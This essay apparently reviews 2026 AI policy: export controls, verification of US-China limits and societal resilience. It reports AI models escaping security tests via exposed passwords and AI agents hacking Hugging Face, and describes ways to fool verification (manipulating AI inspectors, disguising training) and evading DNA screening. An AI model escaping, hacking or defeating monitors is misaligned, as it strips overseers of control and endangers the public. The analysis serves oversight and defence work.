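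The effect of export controls on long-run risk depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives before 2030, as Kokotajlo expects, Huawei will still be years behind, and the controls will have limited China's supply of advanced chips before they can backfire by spurring its domestic industry. If Erdil's median of 2040 is closer, China may have a mature chip industry by then. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* makes a related argument for looser controls, that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may fail while cutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

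### How a stronger position can help or hurt a deal

The willingness of the United States and China to accept limits on AI depends on what each expects if talks fail, which negotiators call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Export controls improve the American alternative, because the United States would race with a larger lead, and worsen the Chinese one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agreement to slow down is worth 50 points to each country, and both have to accept it. Export controls raise the United States' expected payoff from racing by 15 points and lower China's by 15.

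| Situation | US expects from racing | China expects from racing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China reluctant, no controls | 30 | 55 | China refuses |
| China reluctant, with controls | 45 | 40 | Both accept |
| Both willing, no controls | 40 | 40 | Both accept |
| Both willing, with controls | 55 | 25 | US refuses |

The same export controls can bring about a deal or prevent one, depending on which government is refusing to agree.

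The two countries might save the last deal by dividing the 100 points differently. Any split that gives the United States between 55 and 75 is better for both than racing. That range is 20 points wide, the same as without controls (100 − 40 − 40), because the controls only moved value from one side to the other. But if a longer lead also makes racing look safer to Washington and raises the American minimum from 55 to 70, the range shrinks to 5 points (100 − 70 − 25), and a small dispute over inspections could end the talks.

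Failing to reach an agreement matters less if racing really has become safer. The worst outcome is that American leaders overestimate how safe their lead makes them and reject an agreement they needed.

Marsh reports that opinions on export controls vary within the AI Futures Project, and the considerations in the post show how colleagues who share most of their assumptions can still disagree. One might expect superintelligence soon and no agreement in time, and so favor denying China compute to give the United States a lead to spend on alignment. The group's earlier *Why America Wins* treated compute as decisive in such a race and tentatively estimated that the controls made compute around 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Another might see an agreement as the main hope and American reluctance as the main obstacle. That colleague might oppose the controls out of concern about smuggled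 chips, which inspectors may never find, and a Chinese supply chain that no foreign registry covers.

Marsh is more enthusiastic about a compromise in which the United States allows sales of chips with built-in verification hardware. The United States could pair these sales with strict controls on chipmaking equipment, to give Chinese companies a reason to buy chips that a later agreement could cover. Kokotajlo's advice to enforce export controls or repeal them also makes sense, because weakly enforced controls still encourage smuggling and Chinese production but leave the American lead at about eight months.

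### What evidence would decide it

The November rule will test the mechanism's early steps. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, and thinks Chinese labs may move training back to China. If the models those labs release in late 2027 are much more than eight months behind, the loss of rented chips will be a likely cause. If the gap stays the same, efficiency or distillation probably matters more than supporters of the controls believe.

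Researchers can compare Huawei's chip output with Epoch AI's forecast each year. Production well above the forecast would strengthen the case that export controls are speeding up China's chip industry, though nobody can observe how Huawei would have done without them. The most useful evidence on whether the controls help the United States bargain would come from the AI dialogue that the US and Chinese governments set up in September 2026. If Chinese officials offer inspections in return for looser controls, the controls have given Washington something to trade, but they help to secure an agreement only if Washington is willing to loosen them.

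The most important evidence would show whether anyone uses a lead over China for safety. Parrack notes that OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release in September 2026 after safety failures, which set it back by weeks to months. This shows that an American company can stop while China is behind. But the failures forced OpenAI to stop, and it might have done so with a smaller lead too. It would be stronger evidence if companies held models back for longer, or moved more compute into safety research, as the gap with China grew.

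Legislators could already ask each developer and the White House how large a lead would be enough for them to slow down, and what they would do with the time. An official who supports export controls as a way to gain time should be able to name a figure. If nobody will, the controls may still be worth having for military or commercial reasons, but there would be little reason to expect them to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

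## Verification and preparation for international limits on AI development

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the means to slow everyone down together don't exist yet. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

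Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the letter with 1,224 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. By an early tally based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are a poor guide to opinion inside the companies, since many employees may never have seen the letter.

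The letter's signers did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which helped people with different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks humanity has to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for it. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants much stronger limits, complained that the letter was still soft-pedaling. He thinks the security measures and oversight that the signers want time to develop would be useless against machines that had begun to improve themselves.

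Endorsing a possible future slowdown requires little of a company. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### What pacing would involve

In its August response to the letter, IFP found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting closer to automating AI research. It found less evidence on whether automation would be dangerous and whether building the means to slow it is the right response, but thought both claims were plausible enough to justify preparing.

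"Pacing" could mean almost anything from a brief delay to a ban, so IFP ties it to thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed a threshold would, with government encouragement, shift researchers and chips toward safety, defense or wider use of existing models. AI could still improve faster than it does today, but IFP wants to avoid advances as large as the one Anthropic made with its Mythos model arriving every week or every day.

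IFP gives some examples of possible thresholds:

- an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption
- someone uses AI to design and make an effective biological weapon with cheap, commercially available equipment
- misaligned models cause more than a set amount of harm over some period
- models improve by more than a set amount from one version to the next

Fist and Khan, two IFP researchers, suggest in an essay on the blog Noahpinion that thresholds could help opposing camps compromise. Someone who expects automated research to stall gives up little by accepting a limit they think no company will reach.

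The second and third thresholds would be reached very late, though. By the time someone has made an effective weapon with AI, the harm the threshold was supposed to prevent may already be under way. A limit on the speed of improvement would give more warning, but it would depend on benchmarks that companies can dispute. IFP offers these thresholds only as illustrations and wants CAISI to develop the real ones.

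### Why a limit needs checking

Courts and fines can enforce a limit within one country. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. One OpenAI signer of the July letter noted that such an agreement might conflict with competition law. The agreement would also leave Chinese developers free to catch up.

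No court can fine a government that breaks an agreement about AI, so each side has to judge whether the other will cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country expects 50 points if both keep to a limit and 30 if both race. A country that keeps to the limit while the other secretly breaks it gets only 10. If a country thinks the chance that the other will cheat is p, it expects 50(1 − p) + 10p points from keeping to the limit, which is more than the 30 from racing only if p is below 50%.

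Now suppose inspectors would discover cheating quickly, so the honest country could resume its research and end up with 25 points instead of 10. Signing is then better than racing as long as p is below 80%. The country can therefore accept an agreement with a rival it trusts much less, even without counting the cheating that inspections would deter.

IFP thinks a reliable agreement today would require very intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. A government that wanted to stop only dangerous training runs might also have to switch off the AI services that hospitals and businesses use. Better technology would let governments agree on narrower limits.

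### How checking could work

Inspectors would need to know whether a country has chips it hasn't declared, and what the declared ones are doing.

A chip registry is a database of the location and owner of each advanced AI chip. Marsh suggests that the United States start one on its own. The Defense Production Act may already let the government demand this information from American companies, and intelligence agencies could look for chips abroad, since large data centers are hard to hide and give off a lot of heat. Later, the two governments could compare their lists. A registry needs no new technology, so it is the most ready of the options.

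A small gap in a chip registry can hide a lot of compute. Somala and Bye expect Nvidia to make 6 million AI chips in 2026. If a registry missed 1% of them, and those 60,000 chips were as fast as Nvidia's B300, the missing compute would equal about 150,000 H100s, nearly twice the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Outside observers found that site and estimated its size from satellite images, but the top of their range was about four times the bottom. Smuggled chips scattered among small buildings would be harder to find. A registry also doesn't show what anyone is using the chips for.

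A simple power meter could suggest whether a data center is training AI models or running finished ones, without revealing any code or data. Training a large model makes thousands of chips work in step, which causes large peaks in electricity use. Running a finished model, called inference, usually draws less power and draws it more evenly. Early evidence suggests that the two are easy to distinguish if nobody tries to hide anything. Nobody knows how well the method would work against an operator who made training look like inference or tampered with the meter, though disguising the work would probably waste computing power. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, may be hard to classify because much of it consists of running the model.

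Inspectors could also use evidence from the chip itself. Some Nvidia chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which sends a secure statement about the code the chip is running. An inspector could compare this statement with a list of permitted programs. Current versions can report only limited information, and a chip's owner has plenty of time to attack it with laboratory equipment. American and Chinese inspectors would also each need a reason to believe reports from the other country's chips.

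Zero-knowledge proofs could replace some of this trust, because they can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model or the question. Producing these proofs currently takes far too much extra computation for frontier models, but the methods can improve quickly. An industry competition called ZPrize paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge methods, and the average speed-ups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times.

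With spot checks, a data center operator declares what each computing job did, and an automatic system reruns a random few to see whether the results match. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which 100 are part of a forbidden training run, and the system reruns 2% of all jobs. The chance of catching at least one forbidden job that month is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the operator hides only 10 forbidden jobs a month, the chance falls to 18% in the first month but reaches 91% over a year. Spot checks are therefore likely to catch large or long-running violations at declared sites, but they can't detect violations on undeclared chips.

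IFP also describes AI inspectors. Both sides would agree on an AI system and let it read their confidential records. It would report only whether there was a violation, and the two sides would then erase its memory. A country could try to manipulate the inspector with specially written text, and IFP expects a constant contest between such attempts and defenses against them.

Marsh proposes retrofit kits that would make data centers inference-only, able to run approved models but not train new ones. The kits would prevent forbidden training instead of detecting it. Companies could keep selling their current models, so they would have less reason to fight an agreement than if inspectors unplugged their chips. Marsh wants public money for a working design, followed by trials in small American data centers. The government would eventually need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. The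 equipment is still only an idea, and it would leave an important gap, since an inference-only data center could still run AI research agents that help design the next model.

Some limits may be impossible to check. IFP gives the example of a rule that allows reinforcement learning only if it makes models safer, because an inspector would have to judge the purpose of the training. Negotiators will probably do better to choose limits that engineers can check than to agree on an ideal limit first and then ask engineers to enforce it.

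### A consortium for a very small field

Barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, by a measure IFP calls optimistic. Most of the promising ideas have never become working prototypes, partly because researchers can't get the hardware. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for experiments might cost tens of millions.

IFP wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which would decide what governments and companies need to be able to check and by when. It would fund research teams, lend them hardware, and coordinate the building of a data center whose work outsiders can verify. Philanthropists could start it without the US government, but IFP doubts that the leading companies would then cooperate closely.

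The consortium would also run a cheating competition. Each team would get a small cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for several hundred chips, and sign mock agreements, such as a promise to run models but not train them. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had broken one. This would expose flaws that a friendly demonstration would miss, but it wouldn't show what a national intelligence service could do, such as blackmail an employee or hide a flaw in the hardware at the factory.

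Chinese officials may suspect that verification devices from an American-led program are spying tools. IFP accepts that government involvement could reduce foreign confidence, but thinks speed matters more than early international support. That choice is reasonable for basic research but riskier for the final devices, because an agreement needs equipment that both sides trust. Publishing the designs and inviting Chinese engineers to attack them would help build that trust.

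### The case for starting now

Supporters of this work think it has high leverage because it costs little, takes a long time to develop and must be done before any deal. Waiting also makes the work harder, because chipmakers add millions of chips a year and China is learning to make more of its own. A registry that starts in 2029 would have far more hardware to trace than one that starts in 2027.

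Nuclear arms control provides some evidence that detection technology can influence what a treaty covers. The Pentagon's research agency began Project Vela, a program to detect nuclear explosions, around 1959, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because the three countries couldn't agree on the inspections needed to check for underground tests.

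The comparison with nuclear arms control has limits. A nuclear test is easy to detect and has no commercial use, whereas a training run takes place inside a building that may be doing valuable, permitted work the rest of the time. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build one, but it is harder to check a training run without seeing trade secrets.

The leverage formula gives a rough estimate of what such research could be worth. Suppose that spending $100 million on it would raise the chance that willing governments can reach a working agreement from 20% to 50%, and that the agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. If there is a 10% chance that governments will be willing, the expected cut is 0.1 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.045 percentage points, or 4.5 basis points, at a cost of about $22 million per basis point. If that chance is only 1%, the cost rises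 to about $220 million per basis point.

Either price exceeds the threshold of about $5.4 million that Sempere suggests for private funders. But a government that values each of its 340 million citizens' lives at $10 million should be willing to pay about $340 billion to reduce extinction risk by one basis point. On these invented numbers, the research is well worth the cost to a government even if an agreement is very unlikely.

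The calculation leaves out ways that verification could do harm, the worst of which is false confidence. If American officials trust a verification system that Chinese engineers have secretly defeated, or the reverse, the honest side may slow down while the other gains a decisive lead. IFP's cheating competition addresses this risk, which is a good reason to run it before negotiators rely on the technology.

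### If algorithms improve faster than inspectors can count chips

All these methods depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of chips, which may not remain true. IFP estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years. Inspectors would then have to look for a few server racks instead of huge data centers.

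Compute limits that covered experiments could slow this trend as well as training runs, because developers find better algorithms partly by running many experiments. But researchers would still have ideas, and some improvements need little compute to test. Chip-based verification is therefore best suited to a delay of a few years, during which governments would have to make progress on safety or find another way to control the technology. Delaying superintelligence for decades would require much more, possibly including limits on research itself.

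### Surveillance and control of the approved list

Governments can also use a system for checking foreign data centers to monitor their own citizens' computing. Tyler Cowen raised this objection to security features on chips in 2023. Governments could reduce the danger by covering only large clusters, since few individuals own a thousand advanced chips, and by using devices that reveal as little as possible, such as power meters. But if algorithms keep improving, officials will have a reason to check smaller and smaller machines, so an agreement that at first covers a few hundred data centers could eventually reach ordinary businesses.

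Inference-only data centers would run only models on an approved list, so whoever controls the list decides which AI a country can use. A president could approve only models that favor the government. Even a fairly managed list would protect the companies whose models were already on it when training stopped from new competitors. An independent body could manage the list under published rules, with a right of appeal, but two rival governments would have to accept the same body or check each other's.

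Verification may also conflict with security. IFP warns that some verification devices would give spies, or an AI system running inside a data center, another way to attack the facility. IFP therefore recommends building the most secure data center and the most verifiable one as separate projects. An agreement would eventually need data centers that are both secure enough and verifiable enough.

### What the United States and China have put in writing

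The simplest objection is that governments will never agree to a limit. In September 2026, Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Before the summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow.

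Even so, the two governments had already held their first AI dialogue, Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After the summit, each published a short text with nearly the same content. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The coordination was loose enough that the White House announced an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI.

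The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The table shows which commitments appear in the September texts and which come from US Treasury Secretary Bessent.

| Subject | Form of the commitment | What is still unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments' written statements, September | Whether it will lead to any limits |
| Channel for reporting serious AI incidents | Both governments' written statements, September | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
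| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Expected by Scott Bessent in remarks before the November meeting | How much each side will share |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Announced by Bessent in a television interview after the meeting | How it would work, and how anyone would check |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes gaps in the plan for an incident channel, which some people compare to the Cold War "red telephone". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the planned exchange on testing. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

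The terms of the military agreement, which sounds like the most important result, are vague. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives Bessent's account of the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Verifying compliance would also be extremely hard, since an inspector would have to know what happened inside a foreign military's command system.

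None of these commitments covers verification. IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other or rely on a third party. Companies from both countries also use data centers elsewhere, so other governments would have to take part. American and Chinese companies both signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which is a modest precedent for shared guidelines.

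Marsh suggests a first agreement that sets no limits on AI. The United States and China would share information about their AI progress and let each other inspect their largest data centers. A government that wants to win the race could still sign, because neither country would have to slow down, and inspectors would learn which methods work while mistakes would still do little harm. However, Chinese officials would have to let Americans into sites that might contain smuggled Nvidia chips, and American companies would have to accept Chinese inspectors near their most valuable secrets. Starting with power meters at one data center in each country would be easier.

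## Making society more resistant to AI-caused harm

Inspectors can check only the data centers they know about, and chip controls become less effective as algorithms improve. If dangerous AI eventually reaches people whom rules don't restrain, governments can still limit the damage those people do. IFP calls this AI resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. Much of the work is routine, such as fixing old software and stockpiling masks.

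### A race between two dates

A defense works best if it is in place before the capability it guards against becomes widely available. Policy can help by speeding up the defense or delaying the capability.

For example, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model so that they can find weaknesses in important software. If IFP's estimate of an eight-month lag is right, an equivalent model would become widely available in early December. The lag may be shorter for hacking capabilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, implies a date as early as October 7.

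Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a serious flaw on May 1 in a free program that hospitals use. The times below are invented, though Moody's found that organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting.

| Step | Time needed | Finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm the flaw and report it | 2 months | July 1 |
| Write and test a fix | 1 month | August 1 |
| Install the fix in hospitals | 3 months | November 1 |

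If the equivalent model arrives on December 7, the hospitals are ready with five weeks to spare. If it arrives on October 7, they are exposed for 25 days. Confirming the flaw in one month instead of two would protect them by October 1, in time for either date. Delaying the model by a month would also protect them, but unlike the fix, a delay is temporary.

The example understates the challenge for defenders, because publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. IFP estimates that AI's hacking capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, by the time other models catch up with Mythos, the most advanced models will be about three times as capable at hacking (2^(8/5) ≈ 3) and may find flaws that Mythos missed.

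### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Glasswing has found far more flaws than are publicly recorded as fixed. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public figures, of which only 217 were marked as fixed by early November. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

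Much of the delay comes before anyone can write a fix. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The company has since sent thousands of unverified reports to software maintainers who asked for them, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports, and 19 of the 34 he had analyzed weren't vulnerabilities.

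These figures cover only open-source software, though. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without telling anyone. Anthropic says its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That count comes from a survey of some partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws they fixed.

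The British government has had more success on its own systems. Two pilots helped it identify and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Owning the software probably helped, because a government can order its own staff to install a fix.

Early access also depends on giving strong models to the right people. Anthropic now offers vetted security teams three levels of access. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, its safeguards blocked 46 for users at the basic defensive level. They blocked none for users at the next level, who are authorized to test systems by attacking them. At that level the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. A criminal who stole an account at that level would therefore get nearly everything the restrictions were meant to withhold.

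### What attackers did in 2026

The expected wave of attacks didn't come for much of the year. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission.

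These attackers didn't need the best models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability in July, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. The NCSC says that attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. An AI agent can take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that a person might have missed for years.

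The defenses already exist, which is encouraging for resilience, but many organizations still haven't adopted them. The NCSC's Dave Chismon also thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker's software can detect whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't, but a person has to approve each step a defender's software takes, because a bad patch on a live system can shut down the business it was supposed to protect.

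Organizations may soon have to patch their systems much faster. On December 1, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organizations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC now wants organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. Organizations that currently take three months to install patches would need different staffing and equipment as well as better habits.

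### IFP's cybersecurity proposals

IFP wants a larger version of Glasswing called Operation Patchlight. Over three years, it would give defenders of critical infrastructure free AI security tools and computing time, and coordinate work between AI companies and open-source maintainers. Judging by Glasswing's first seven months, the money would probably do more good if much of it paid people to check reports and install fixes.

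A second project, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. This would remove whole classes of flaws, so nobody would have to find them one at a time. IFP wants the most important software libraries translated before 2030. The translations would need careful testing, because AI-written code can introduce new flaws.

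IFP also recommends extra protection for cloud and IT companies that hold passwords for thousands of customers, since one break-in can give attackers access to all of them. It wants companies to share data on attacks, use AI to monitor continuously for intruders, and test American AI systems for "sleeper agents", harmful behavior hidden in a model to be activated later.

### Biological threats

Biology is a harder case because a defense can take years to build and an attack may happen only once. It is still unclear how much AI helps an attacker. IFP says that, as of mid-2025, researchers had measured no significant effect on novices' ability to make biological weapons. Models have kept improving since then. They can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

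IFP thinks attackers have a massive advantage over defenders. Attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can increasingly supply. Defenders are held back more by the need for factories, equipment and buildings, which AI can't speed up nearly as much.

The first line of defense is to stop people from getting the materials. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. An attacker could also split an order among several companies, or use AI to design a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble the known ones.

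US policy on screening has stalled. The Biden administration published a framework in 2024 that tied federal research funding to buying from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 called for a revised version within 90 days, and in August 2026 IFP was still asking the White House science office to produce it. IFP also wants Congress to make screening compulsory through the American Biotechnology Competitiveness Act. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member governments must approve before it becomes law. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024.

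If prevention fails, early detection limits the spread. IFP wants the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The agency would add it to existing checks of wastewater, travelers and hospital patients. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier would mean about one-eleventh as many infections when the response begins (2^(14/4) ≈ 11).

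Protective equipment works before anyone has identified the pathogen. A good respirator filters an engineered virus as well as a natural one, so IFP wants Congress to keep a stockpile ready for the first day of a pandemic. IFP also wants large trials of ways to clean indoor air, including far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs. Scientists usually have to identify a pathogen before they can develop a vaccine against it. Governments can shorten the delay by paying to keep factories ready between emergencies and by promising in advance to buy antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

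All these measures would also help against a natural pandemic. Their main weakness is that they are hard to sustain, because respirators expire and idle factories need money every year, even when pandemics get little attention.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

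They answer that restricting access relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear nonproliferation was very costly, but it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or some equally scarce material. AI has no equivalent, in their view, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the most advanced models within months. A government that wanted to keep capable models from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps researchers' movements, and tighten those restrictions as the technology improved. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the effort and leave a society that had relied on it with few other defenses.

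Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is in cybersecurity. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years. Defenders used them as well as attackers, and had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early years of the internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites, were painful. They expect this transition to be difficult too, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

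They make a similar argument about the later steps of a biological attack. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials without controlling AI. Screening is itself a chokepoint, and one supplier that doesn't screen orders can undermine it, but it restricts a much narrower activity than limits on publishing AI models would.

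They are open to some restrictions. They think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time, and they regard chip export controls as a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can act alone against a few AI companies. That difficulty is a serious problem for their proposal, because a government that can't carry out ordinary policy well may not build the defenses in time.

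### Threats that resilience may not stop

Preparing defenses before a new AI capability spreads assumes that careful people get the capability first and have some months to prepare. Defenders can lose those months if a company loses control of its newest internal model. Those outside the company will never have seen anything like it, and the best tool for fighting it may be the model itself. The same problem arises if the company's leaders use the model to seize power.

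*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is deeply wrong to assume people can control advanced AI without technical breakthroughs. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because the more dangerous AI is, the more important it is that defenses keep up.

Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all escaped during security tests in the summer of 2026 and reached real-world systems, most by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Better ordinary security on those systems would have stopped some of them. A more capable model could find less obvious ways in, or persuade an employee to help. The British government has begun planning for incidents involving AI agents, which it expects could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it is used to.

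Resilience also depends on learning from failure. Hospitals can recover from one cyberattack and prepare better for the next, but nobody can learn from an event that kills everyone or leaves an AI system permanently in charge. An engineered pathogen could cause something close to this if it spread widely before anyone detected it. Stockpiles and clean air would still save lives, perhaps enough to keep essential services running, but only if governments had paid for them beforehand.

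### How much of the risk resilience can reach

Spending on resilience is a strong low-regret policy because it would lead to fewer ransomware attacks and milder pandemics. Those benefits would make it worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrives, or if AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks are much less likely to cause a catastrophe than the experts in the Delphi study thought.

The effect of resilience work on long-run risk depends on where that risk comes from. Suppose a resilience program would remove 30% of the risk from misuse and 2% of the risk from loss of control. Someone who thinks misuse makes up 80% of the total risk, and loss of control the rest, would expect the program to remove about 24% of the total (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2%). If they thought misuse made up only 10%, they would expect it to remove about 5% (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%).

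The second person may still have more reason to fund the program. If they put the total risk at 50%, removing 5% of it cuts the risk by about 2.4 percentage points. If the first person puts the total at 1%, the cut is only about 0.24 points. The two would disagree mainly about what else to do, since the second person would still put the remaining risk at over 47% and would want limits on AI development as well.

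Public money also makes more difference in some places than in others. Microsoft has its own reasons to fix Windows, so public money for that would change little. It would probably achieve more if it went to volunteer software maintainers and small hospitals, which can't afford security staff, or to respirator stockpiles, which no company has much reason to keep for the whole country.

Resilience could also weaken the case for caution. IFP expects better defenses to raise the level of danger at which governments would need to slow AI research. That is reasonable if the defenses work against that danger. But a company could cite better-patched hospital software as a reason to keep automating its research, even though the patches are little evidence that it can control the resulting models.
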